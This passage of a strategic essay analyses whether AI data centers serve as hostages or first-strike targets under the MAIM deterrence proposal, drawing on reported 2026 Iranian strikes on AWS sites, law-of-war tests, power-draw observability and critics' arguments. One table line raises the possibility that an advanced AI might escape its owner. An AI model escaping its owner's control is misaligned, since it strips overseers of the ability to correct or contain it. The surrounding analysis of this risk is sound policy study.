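| Running military and intelligence systems | Speed and accuracy in finding and hitting targets | An enemy who fights less well | A military headquarters |
| Training the next model | The run in progress, and the chips for the next one | Time, and perhaps escape from domination | The Osirak reactor before it was running |
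| AI research | Experiments, and the pace of later progress | A slower competitor | Peenemünde, the German rocket laboratory that Britain bombed in 1943 |

A data center comes closest to being a hostage when it does civilian work. A fire at a single data center in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A Chinese leader who destroyed the machines behind American card payments and hospital records would enrage the public and leave every American missile intact. But unlike a city, civilian computing can move. A company with good backups can run the same software somewhere else, so the damage is worst in the first days.

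Armed forces increasingly rely on the same commercial machines. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Amazon hosts the American Maven Smart System, which analyzes battlefield data, and that Ukraine's battle management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud. Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, on his alarm at the thought of AI software failing in the middle of a war. Destroying these machines would weaken an opponent, as hitting a silo would, but the loss would fall mainly on conventional forces. As far as is publicly known, orders to missile submarines don't pass through a commercial cloud.

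Training is the hardest data center work to classify as city-like or silo-like. Destroying a cluster in the middle of a training run doesn't immediately weaken the owner's armed forces. It delays the model, but the length of the delay is disputed. Developers limit the loss by saving copies of the partly trained model as they go, and can resume from the last copy if they have other chips. Once training is finished, the weights fit on a few disks and the company can send them anywhere. Bombing the building would then slow the next model without affecting the finished one.

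Research covers the many experiments developers run to learn how to build better models. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing went to research and development, and that a small part of that went to final training runs of the models it released. Some research consists of running finished models, for instance to write code or generate training data, so the chips do the same work as when they answer customers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) groups this "inference for research" with training as the work that raises the most serious strategic risks.

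Nobody knows how much computing goes to training and how much to inference. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has shifted decisively toward inference, but also a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. So one can't assume that a typical large site is mostly civilian.

### One building can do all four

The mix of work on a campus can change within hours. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and an operator changes a machine's job by loading different software and weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in early 2025 that it did this every day. It used its machines to answer users during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell.

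Not every data center can do every kind of AI work. Some chips are designed only for inference, and a cluster without very fast links between its machines is poor at large training runs. Secret military work usually needs separate, specially approved facilities. But a campus built for frontier training has the best chips and the fastest links, so it can do nearly everything else. Agreements to keep data centers exposed are about these campuses.

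Neither a city nor a silo can change as quickly and invisibly as a data center can. Emptying a city takes days and fills the roads, and building a silo takes months or years, so satellites would detect either. The closest older parallel is an airport, which can handle airliners in the morning and troop transports in the afternoon, but an observer can see which aircraft are on the runway.

A data center that has only ever served customers could also be used to train models, so a rival must judge a site partly by what it could be doing next week. If two governments agreed to spare civilian sites, each would have a reason to do its most sensitive training at one.

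### The strikes of 2026

Until March 2026, arguments about bombing data centers were hypothetical. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a deliberate military attack on commercial data centers.

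The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. AWS divides each region into "availability zones," which it keeps physically apart so that one accident can't stop them all. That precaution failed because the attack hit more than one zone. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that it crippled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to NDTV, three large Emirati banks, the payments firm Hubpay and the ride-hailing company Careem were among the businesses that reported serious disruption.

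Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS admitted it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By then most customers had moved elsewhere. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had "destroyed" the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no effect on Amazon's services. Any value the site had as a hostage in March was mostly gone by July, because the building was nearly empty.

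Iran gave different reasons for its attacks at different times. In March its Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). This treats the building as a military target. In April the Guards claimed strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain as a response to the killing of Iranians, but also spoke of "disabling the terror machine" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). The July attack was a reprisal for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant. By then Iran was treating the data center largely as a hostage, to be attacked in retaliation for harm done to Iran.

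The data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were poor hostages, because the losses fell largely on Emirati and Bahraini bank customers, while the government Iran most wanted to influence was in Washington. Iran may also have had no special interest in data centers and hit them because they were large, fragile buildings without air defenses of their own. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries and also hit airports and hotels.

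### Bank Sepah

On March 11 a missile hit a building in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays Iran's soldiers and Revolutionary Guards. The Jerusalem Post identified the building as the bank's data center and expected the strike to halt salary payments for a time. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the strike did disrupt military pay. If so, the attackers, whom Iran identified as the United States and Israel, gained a military benefit by interrupting civilian banking, because the same machines served soldiers and civilians.

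But reports disagree about what the missile hit. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) describes a digital security center, a Reuters report in ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), describes an administrative building, and IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) describes a branch. IranWire adds that online services had begun failing the day before, at a second bank as well, and that damage to one building would not normally cause such failures. The Jerusalem Post attributes the earlier failures to an apparent cyberattack. The missile may have disrupted Iranian military pay much less than the early reports suggested.

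Iran's reaction to the bank strike is clearer. State television said that several employees had died, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. Iran's military headquarters said it was now free to attack American and Israeli banks in the region, and the Guards told people to stay a kilometer away from any bank. The same day, an outlet close to the Guards published a list of 29 sites belonging to American technology companies. The strike on one bank building had at least given Iran a public reason to widen its threats.

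These cases offer little guidance on a contest between the United States and China. The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud facilities, not frontier training clusters, so the strikes could not have delayed a leading model. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was already under heavy bombardment, so hitting a data center did not risk starting a war. The sites were in third countries, which made them less risky targets than buildings in Texas. The $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates is a much closer match. Iran threatened it but didn't strike it, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iran may have been deterred, or it may have lacked a good opportunity.

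The strikes show that cheap drones can put a large data center out of action for many months, and that a government at war will readily describe a commercial data center as military.

### When is a data center a lawful target?

The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that this depends on how the particular building is used, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't by themselves make an Amazon building a lawful target. Processing intelligence for an army would qualify a data center, but storing park rangers' personnel records would not.

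ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), UNIDIR and Just Security all find no public evidence that the Gulf data centers were serving military operations. According to Just Security, the United States probably did not keep its most sensitive work there, because US rules generally require military data to stay inside the country or on American bases. An attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian, so bombing it to find out what it does is unlawful. If the sites had no military use and none was intended, the strikes broke the law.

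A data center that does both military and civilian work is harder to judge. The American and Israeli view is that military use makes the whole building a target, and the attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, and must hold back if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. These positions differ widely for a cloud data center, which may hold both an army's maps and a nation's bank accounts. Even the stricter view would not count everything that happened in the Gulf, because it excludes mere inconvenience, such as being unable to open a banking app. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments and companies should keep military work out of civilian ones so that they don't become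 targets.

Just Security describes a similar separation of military and civilian uses as one way to meet the duty to shield civilians from attack. Separation would also make it clearer that a purely civilian site is a hostage and a purely military site is a target. But it wouldn't separate a training run from a chat service, because both can be civilian.

Training the next model doesn't fit the legal test for a military target well. According to Just Security, a data center must be in current or planned military use, so having once trained a model that an army now uses isn't enough. A speculative military advantage isn't enough either. The Pentagon's law of war manual is more permissive because it doesn't require the advantage to be immediate. A training run that might produce a decisive military system in a year falls somewhere between these positions.

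All these rules apply once a war has begun, but a strike under MAIM would probably come in peacetime, so the attacker would first have to justify using force at all. The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, which the UN Security Council unanimously condemned. Before the Gulf strikes, Rough (2025) asked in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* whether even a preemptive cyberattack on a Chinese data center training military AI would be an act of war or a necessary deterrent, and found no settled answer.

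The legal and strategic tests both depend on whether destroying a data center gives the attacker an advantage. The data center can be a lawful target only if there is such an advantage, and then it is not a pure hostage. Without one, it may be a good hostage, but carrying out the threat to destroy it would be a crime. Strategists who relied on exposed cities faced the same problem.

### What can a rival see?

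*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers, describes how American analysts could see China buying large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Such a false alarm could lead to sabotage and retaliation. Analysts could also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond. For MAIM to work, both governments must avoid both mistakes.

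Satellites are good at measuring a data center's size. According to Help Net Security, a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana site Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts and that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws 295. Heat images can also show whether the cooling is running, but the chillers look much the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

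A site's power use offers better clues. In a big training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta reported in 2024 that this could make the power use of a whole data center jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. The power use of a chat service instead follows its users' activity, rising by day and falling at night. An intelligence agency that could measure a site's power use second by second might therefore be able to tell whether it was training a model or running a chat service.

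Power draw is an unreliable way to tell training from inference. Sudden swings in demand are bad for the grid, so operators smooth them with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work, which hides the pattern even if no one intends to. Brookings notes that American developers are quickly adding power plants on site, and a utility's meters would show little of the power these plants supply. Newer training methods also blur the difference, because much of the work in teaching a model to reason consists of running it on many problems and rewarding good answers, which closely resembles ordinary inference.

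Inspectors inside the building could do much better. They could check the links between machines, read the logs that record each job, and test whether the work matched what the owner had declared. But their findings would go out of date as soon as the operator changed the work, so they would need to stay or leave instruments behind. And anyone who can tell what a training run is for can probably learn something about how to copy it. AI Frontiers makes the same point about espionage, which can reassure a government and also help its developers catch up.

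Even a perfect view of the chips might not show a government how far a rival's AI has advanced. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers credited much of their progress to better algorithms, which satellites cannot see. AI Frontiers argues that a government would also have to follow new algorithms, architectures and training methods at a dozen or more laboratories, and that these could advance in sudden bursts.

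Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this when they called for transparency that would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They relied mainly on espionage for the near term and hoped that AI systems might help with verification later, when development needs fewer chips or less concentrated ones. AI Frontiers doubts that either government would distinguish the two accurately and in time, and objects that the verification tools do not yet exist.

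Espionage is the most convincing part of their answer. The engineers who work on a training run know its purpose, so one well-placed informant could reveal what years of satellite pictures could not. AI Frontiers expects espionage to work better for China, since it considers Chinese companies harder to infiltrate than American ones. If so, Beijing might know what the American data centers it threatens are used for, while Washington would have to guess about Chinese ones.

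Uncertainty about what a data center is doing can make it a more attractive target. Suppose, with invented figures, that destroying a site would be worth 2 to a rival if the site only served customers, and 60 if it was training a decisive model. If the rival thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the site is training such a model, its expected gain from destroying it is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60, or 16.5. That is about eight times the gain if the rival knew the site only served customers. An inspection that cut the chance to 5 percent would lower the expected gain to 4.9, but it would start to rise again after the inspectors left.

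### Half a hostage

If the American or Chinese government lost its country's largest data centers, it would lose an enormous investment and many services its people depend on, and the loss will grow as more of the economy runs on AI. Compute therefore has hostage value. But it meets only half the definition of a hostage, because a rival would gain from the loss of everything except the civilian work.

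The other requirement is hard to meet because the more a country's power depends on AI, the more it would hate to lose its data centers, and the more its rival tends to gain from their loss. Williamson's king could send the daughter his enemy did not want, but a state that wants to use its data centers as hostages has no such choice unless it can prove that a site only serves customers and will continue to do only that.

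Cities were arguably never pure hostages either. Destroying Detroit would have eliminated tank factories as well as people, but deterrence survived because the American missiles were elsewhere. The same is largely true of data centers today. If either government destroyed the other's biggest AI campus, the nuclear forces that might retaliate would still be intact. In that respect, a data center is much more like Detroit than like a silo.

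An attacker might hope to gain more by destroying an AI data center than by destroying a city. A Soviet planner would not have expected the destruction of Detroit to settle who dominated the world ten years later. People who expect superintelligence soon believe something close to that about destroying the right training cluster at the right moment.

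## Would a state gain by striking its rival's data centers first?

Whether a government acted on that belief would depend largely on r and G in the formula for striking first. Here r is the share of its full retaliation that a state can still deliver after its rival has attacked, and G is what a state gains from its rival's loss. Exposed bombers tempted an attacker because r was low, whereas the worry with data centers is mostly that G could be high.

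### Could the victim still hit back?

An attack on either country's largest AI campus would leave its missiles, its submarines and most of its cyber forces intact. The military hackers who might black out an enemy's city work in ordinary offices and need few AI chips. So r is close to 1 today, as it was for cities, and far above the roughly 0.2 for the parked bombers.

That could change as armed forces come to depend on AI. If AI agents did most of a country's hacking, a strike on the machines running them would take away much of its cyber retaliation. If AI systems chose targets and planned air raids, losing them would slow the country's conventional forces. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the weights are easy to copy. An army that kept some chips and copies of the weights in protected places could preserve most of its ability to hit back. Armies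 may not take this precaution, just as SAC never built the bomber shelters that RAND recommended.

A data center could also threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. If the United States used one to search sonar and satellite data for Chinese missile submarines, China would make its own nuclear forces safer by destroying it. The data center would then be a first-strike target even if r were 1. Schelling had hoped that the navy would look hard for a way to find missile submarines and fail.

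James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the search would still fail. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and Fearon includes superintelligence in the term. He argues that a state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation in only two ways, by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch or by stopping them afterwards.

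To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, a state would have to find and hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, many of them dependent on machinery and people, and nobody could rehearse the full attack. Fearon doubts that any AI could give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the odds. The defender could also add decoys and randomize its moves, so that even a superintelligence could not predict them without information it has no way to get. A cyberattack on the defender's command system would probably work only for a while, and the defender could cut that system off from outside networks and fall back on printed codes.

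Fearon thinks stopping the weapons after launch would be even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. He points to Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly because it worried about American missile defenses.

If Fearon is right, AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can outbid the one with the better army.

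Fearon's argument is convincing about a state with varied, well-hidden forces and time to adapt them. It is weaker for a state that hasn't noticed its forces are vulnerable, and the American navy tracked Soviet submarines better than the public knew without anything like AGI. Fearon concedes that large-scale mind control would defeat his case, but answers that people can't sensibly discuss policy if they may imagine any power at all for AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

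Fearon's argument also implies that an AI unable to prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation cannot bring its owner the total dominance that would make it worth bombing. So the fact that keeps r high should also keep G low. But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers expect of it. Rendall and his co-authors add that even a groundless fear of a disarming strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

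### How much would a strike gain?

A state's gain from striking first depends on how bad it thinks losing the AI race would be and how much of that loss a strike would prevent.

The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the same assumptions imply a higher risk of war between great powers. An advantage large enough to justify an all-out race would also justify attacking a rival that is about to gain it.

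China may see less to gain from a first strike. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from the Washington think tank IAPS, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, so China's beliefs about the danger should be close to the truth. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting to steal the technology and put it to better use. A government with that plan would be foolish to bomb the laboratory it hoped to steal from.

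The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also doubts that AGI would bring instant dominance. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, task by task and at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Both findings lower what China would expect to gain from a strike today, though a single alarming intelligence report could raise it again.

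A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long a strike would delay a country in building an AI able to automate AI research, or in building a superintelligence. It combines the amount of computation needed for each goal, adjusted for improvements in software, with forecasts of how much compute the United States and China will have and how quickly software will improve, which happens faster when researchers have more chips. It then removes part of a country's compute and calculates how much later the country would reach the goal. The scenarios differ in the share destroyed, whether the attack also stops the production of new chips, whether it happens once or continues, and what the victim does with the surviving chips.

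Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI compute in a single strike made little difference to the date. Most of the chips that a fast-growing industry will use don't exist yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's compute doubles every year, and that an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves chip production intact. New chips keep arriving on schedule, so the country has 55 percent of its planned compute after one year, 78 percent after two, and 89 percent after three.

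Attacks that also cut off the supply of new chips caused much longer delays in the model, as did attacks that kept destroying new data centers as they opened. Even so, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than about three years. The author's rough range for all the cases is one to five years. The attacker would have to strike at least several dozen targets, many of them on the mainland of a nuclear power.

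The victim could recover much of the lost time by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, a government can take nine-tenths of that compute and give it all to the leading developer for research. Suppose, for illustration, that this developer had a quarter of the country's compute before an attack that destroyed 70 percent of everyone's. Nine-tenths of the remainder is 27 percent of the original total, slightly more than the developer started with. In the model, pooling almost canceled the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip production. After some lighter attacks, the leading developer had more compute than it would have had in peace.

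The author lists several reasons for caution:

- The model covers attacks on compute alone. Cyberattacks or economic pressure might deter better, but nobody knows how well they would work, and the author does not present the results as a case against AI deterrence in general.
- Data on Chinese compute are thin. The author began with an estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's total and assumed that this would fall to 9 percent by the time of an attack.
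- The victim keeps building at the planned pace. Private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centers after an enemy had bombed the old ones, and the government would have to decide whether to replace their money.
- The conclusion that a strike can only delay superintelligence depends on AI greatly speeding up its own improvement.

The last of these matters most. If software improves more slowly than the model assumes and progress depends mainly on chips, losing a campus would delay its owner longer, and G would be larger.

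Even if the numbers are right, an attack on the chip supply would be hard to time. It does the most damage before a country has installed its chips, when there is little evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence. By the time the evidence was strong enough to justify something so drastic, most of the chips would already be in place. The few years gained would also be less useful for negotiating or making AI safer, because the rival government would have proof of hostile intent and every reason to work in secret.

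Delaying a rival by a year or two greatly helps a state that is six months behind but barely helps one that is ten years behind. China has usually been closer to the first case, but the author judged a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, its armed forces are less able to reach across an ocean, and it would damage the supply of chips that its own developers import. An American counterstrike could also leave it further behind than before. China therefore has the stronger motive for a strike but the weaker means, which lowers the risk of one for as long as that remains true.

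### Putting compute into the formula

L is what a state would lose in a full attack on its own data centers. The figures are invented, and peace is worth 0.

| Situation | L | G | r | Chance of being attacked above which striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, retaliation unaffected | 100 | 20 | 1 | 100 percent |
| Equal rivals, some retaliation depends on data centers | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 71 percent |
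| Equal rivals, most retaliation depends on data centers | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 11 percent |
| Trailing state, retaliation by the leader unaffected | 40 | 60 | 1 | None needed: it gains 20 by striking |
| The same trailing state, if a strike prevents only half as much | 40 | 30 | 1 | 100 percent |

Between equal rivals whose missiles and submarines don't depend on their data centers, fear alone never justifies a first strike, as was also true of cities. If r fell to 0.3, a government would strike once it put the chance of attack above about 11 percent, or (30 − 20) / (100 − 6). That situation is more dangerous than the case of the parked bombers, and two countries could reach it if they relied on AI for most of their fighting and kept no reserve outside the data centers.

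The trailing state has a different motive, because it has little compute to lose and can wipe out a lead that frightens it. It gains 60 by striking and loses 40 when the leader retaliates in full, so it comes out 20 ahead even if it never expected an attack. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might accept an exchange of "its rook for an opponent's queen." Reassurance about the leader's present plans does not remove this preventive motive. The leader has no such motive, since with L at 100 and G at 20 it would lose a net 80 by starting the exchange.

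This result is sensitive to how much a strike prevents. If the model of delay is roughly right and a strike prevents only half of what the trailing state fears, G falls to 30 and that state loses 10 in the exchange.

The table also leaves out any war that follows the exchange. Suppose the trailing state would lose 1,000 in such a war. Then a 2 percent chance of war would cancel the gain of 20, and no government could be 98 percent sure that a nuclear power would absorb missiles on its own territory and stop after one reply. At this stage, the leader's nuclear weapons therefore protect its data centers.

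But a government that expected to lose its independence would put G higher than 60. If it put G at 540, it would gain 500 from the exchange, and it would strike unless it thought the chance of the larger war was above 50 percent. People who think a first strike is plausible and people who think it absurd mostly disagree about the value of G. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they point out that Washington risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if one side's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

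### Punishing an attack and punishing a project

A government can avoid nuclear retaliation under MAD simply by not starting a nuclear war, so it gives up little. To avoid attack under MAIM, it must give up an extreme form of the AI development that its companies do every day and profit from.

Sabotage also carries a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation. If a state would gain 100 from a nuclear attack and lose 10,000 in retaliation, anything more than a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If a state can spend 20 on a project that would bring it dominance worth 100, sabotage can at worst waste the 20, so the state will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 percent. Threats to ruin a project must therefore be very reliable to deter it, and the model of delay suggests that physical attacks on compute would not be.

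In April 2025, a month after the MAIM proposal appeared, IAPS researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a broader case against the comparison with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable and ask whether MAIM meets them.

| What makes MAD work | Does MAIM have it? |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | No. AI improves by small steps, and none of them resembles a missile launch |
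| An attack that everyone can see coming | No. A state could hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous it is |
| Certainty about who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Unclear, because nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks will be able to do |
| Retaliation that succeeds | Unclear. Developers can rebuild a site or move the work elsewhere |
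| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear. An advanced AI might escape its owner |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Not yet |

They also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Most governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, and MAIM would work only if they came to see large training runs as something like acts of war. A strike could also bring retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even by sabotaging an American project with software. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

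Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr raised several of the same doubts, and some harsher ones, for RAND in March 2025. Mazarr has since restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. The threat of attack might also encourage a state to sprint to superintelligence, because if it got there before its rival acted, it could block the attack. Mazarr thinks the worst result would be both countries watching each other with near paranoia, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

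Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which a state could seize total control, and he thinks leaders who understood this would be calmer. He may be right, but a government that trails by a year might not want to wait to find out.

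His group's most awkward objection is that such a threat gives a state little incentive to stop its AI project. The state loses the project if it gives in, and it loses no more if it refuses and its rival carries out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope the rival doesn't act.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They argue that MAIM is preemption, not retaliation, so it shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state disrupts a project it sees as an imminent threat without waiting to be attacked, so it needs no second-strike force. It also matters little whether anyone can prove who did it, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to be careful whoever the saboteur is.

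They propose one red line, the point at which a large number of AI systems begin to do AI research entirely on their own. They call this an intelligence recursion. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond, though David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned that it could take only days or weeks. They also see some value in leaving red lines vague. Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested that threshold.

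Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race despite the threat, but they think MAIM would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Minor sabotage would show it how seriously its rivals took the matter. If it kept racing anyway, its rivals would know its intentions and could decide what to do next. They don't expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections.

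Their last argument is that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and panicky leaders would make that race dangerous even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as a form of self-defense.

They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without MAIM, since the trailing state in the table gains by striking either way. They are also right that a saboteur can deter without being identified. The threat of limited, deniable sabotage is also easier to believe than the threat of an air raid. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing a rival's weights is also a way of maiming its project, because it narrows the gap. A state that can steal its rival's model has much less to gain by bombing its data center.

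But even if MAIM is preemption and doesn't require the saboteur to be able to retaliate, it still requires the victim to hold back, and a nuclear-armed victim might not. The comparison with Iran hides this risk because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Even so, five months after Hendrycks and Khoja published their essay, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones soon hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Repeated efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program had not settled the dispute or kept it from growing.

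The reply also weakens the comparison with exposed cities. Nobody planned to destroy Leningrad to stop the Soviet Union from becoming stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja want data centers to be open to attack because a rival would gain by wrecking the most dangerous ones, which makes those data centers first-strike targets by definition. MAIM also advises governments to leave their data centers unprotected, which makes a strike more likely to succeed and so raises G, and to build them far from cities, which gives an attacker less reason to expect a large war afterwards. Mueller mentions the opposite idea, that a state might place valuable sites near civilians so that an enemy would expect a strong response.

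### When would a preventive attack be likeliest?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage as close to inevitable if a state makes an open bid for dominance. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the factors that push states toward preventive war to three AGI scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

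The second finding deserves more attention than it has received, because the debate over MAIM is mostly about a trailing state that strikes to prevent a monopoly. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works. It might also expect to weaken the victim's retaliation, which would lower r as well as raise G. The trailing state has to act on guesses about a machine that doesn't exist yet, against a rival whose forces are intact.

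The closest historical case is the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s, when Truman did not take von Neumann's advice to start a preventive war. But Truman lacked the means to win quickly, and a government that believed it had a superintelligence might think it had them.

According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the later version of the study also raised a dilemma for people who advise governments. The newsletter's answer to whether the race makes war more likely is yes, "if people believe in powerful AI." An adviser who convinces leaders that AGI will change everything may prepare them for it but may also persuade them that a rival's data centers are worth bombing. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to oversell the military value of AGI. He admits this would be hard, because AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it to their investors.

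The more ordinary danger might be an attack during a war that began over something else. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and his co-authors think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Once the two countries were fighting, the prospect of starting a war would no longer deter them, though the fear of a nuclear war still would.

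CNAS divides the coming competition over AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge of it, one has it alone, and both have it. A state's motive to prevent a monopoly would be strongest when its rival was on the verge of AGI. Once one country had AGI alone, it would have a motive to preserve its monopoly. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and then neither government would know which motive to fear in the other. It expects the push toward AGI to raise the risk of military conflict or disaster.

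CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it would intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. It also wants the government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing. The wording leaves open whether intervention means export controls, sabotage or something more severe. Rehearsing is sensible for a government that might otherwise have to improvise, and it may well show the participants how little a strike would achieve. But if Beijing learned of the rehearsals, it would raise its estimate of the chance of attack.

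## Should AI data centers be left exposed or built to survive an attack?

A government that learned of such rehearsals might decide to protect its data centers. Cold War theory can be used to argue for or against this. Strategists advised the superpowers to leave their cities undefended, because a government whose cities are protected has less to lose in a war and may take more risks. They also advised burying, hiding or scattering the weapons that would retaliate, so that the enemy would have no reason to shoot first.

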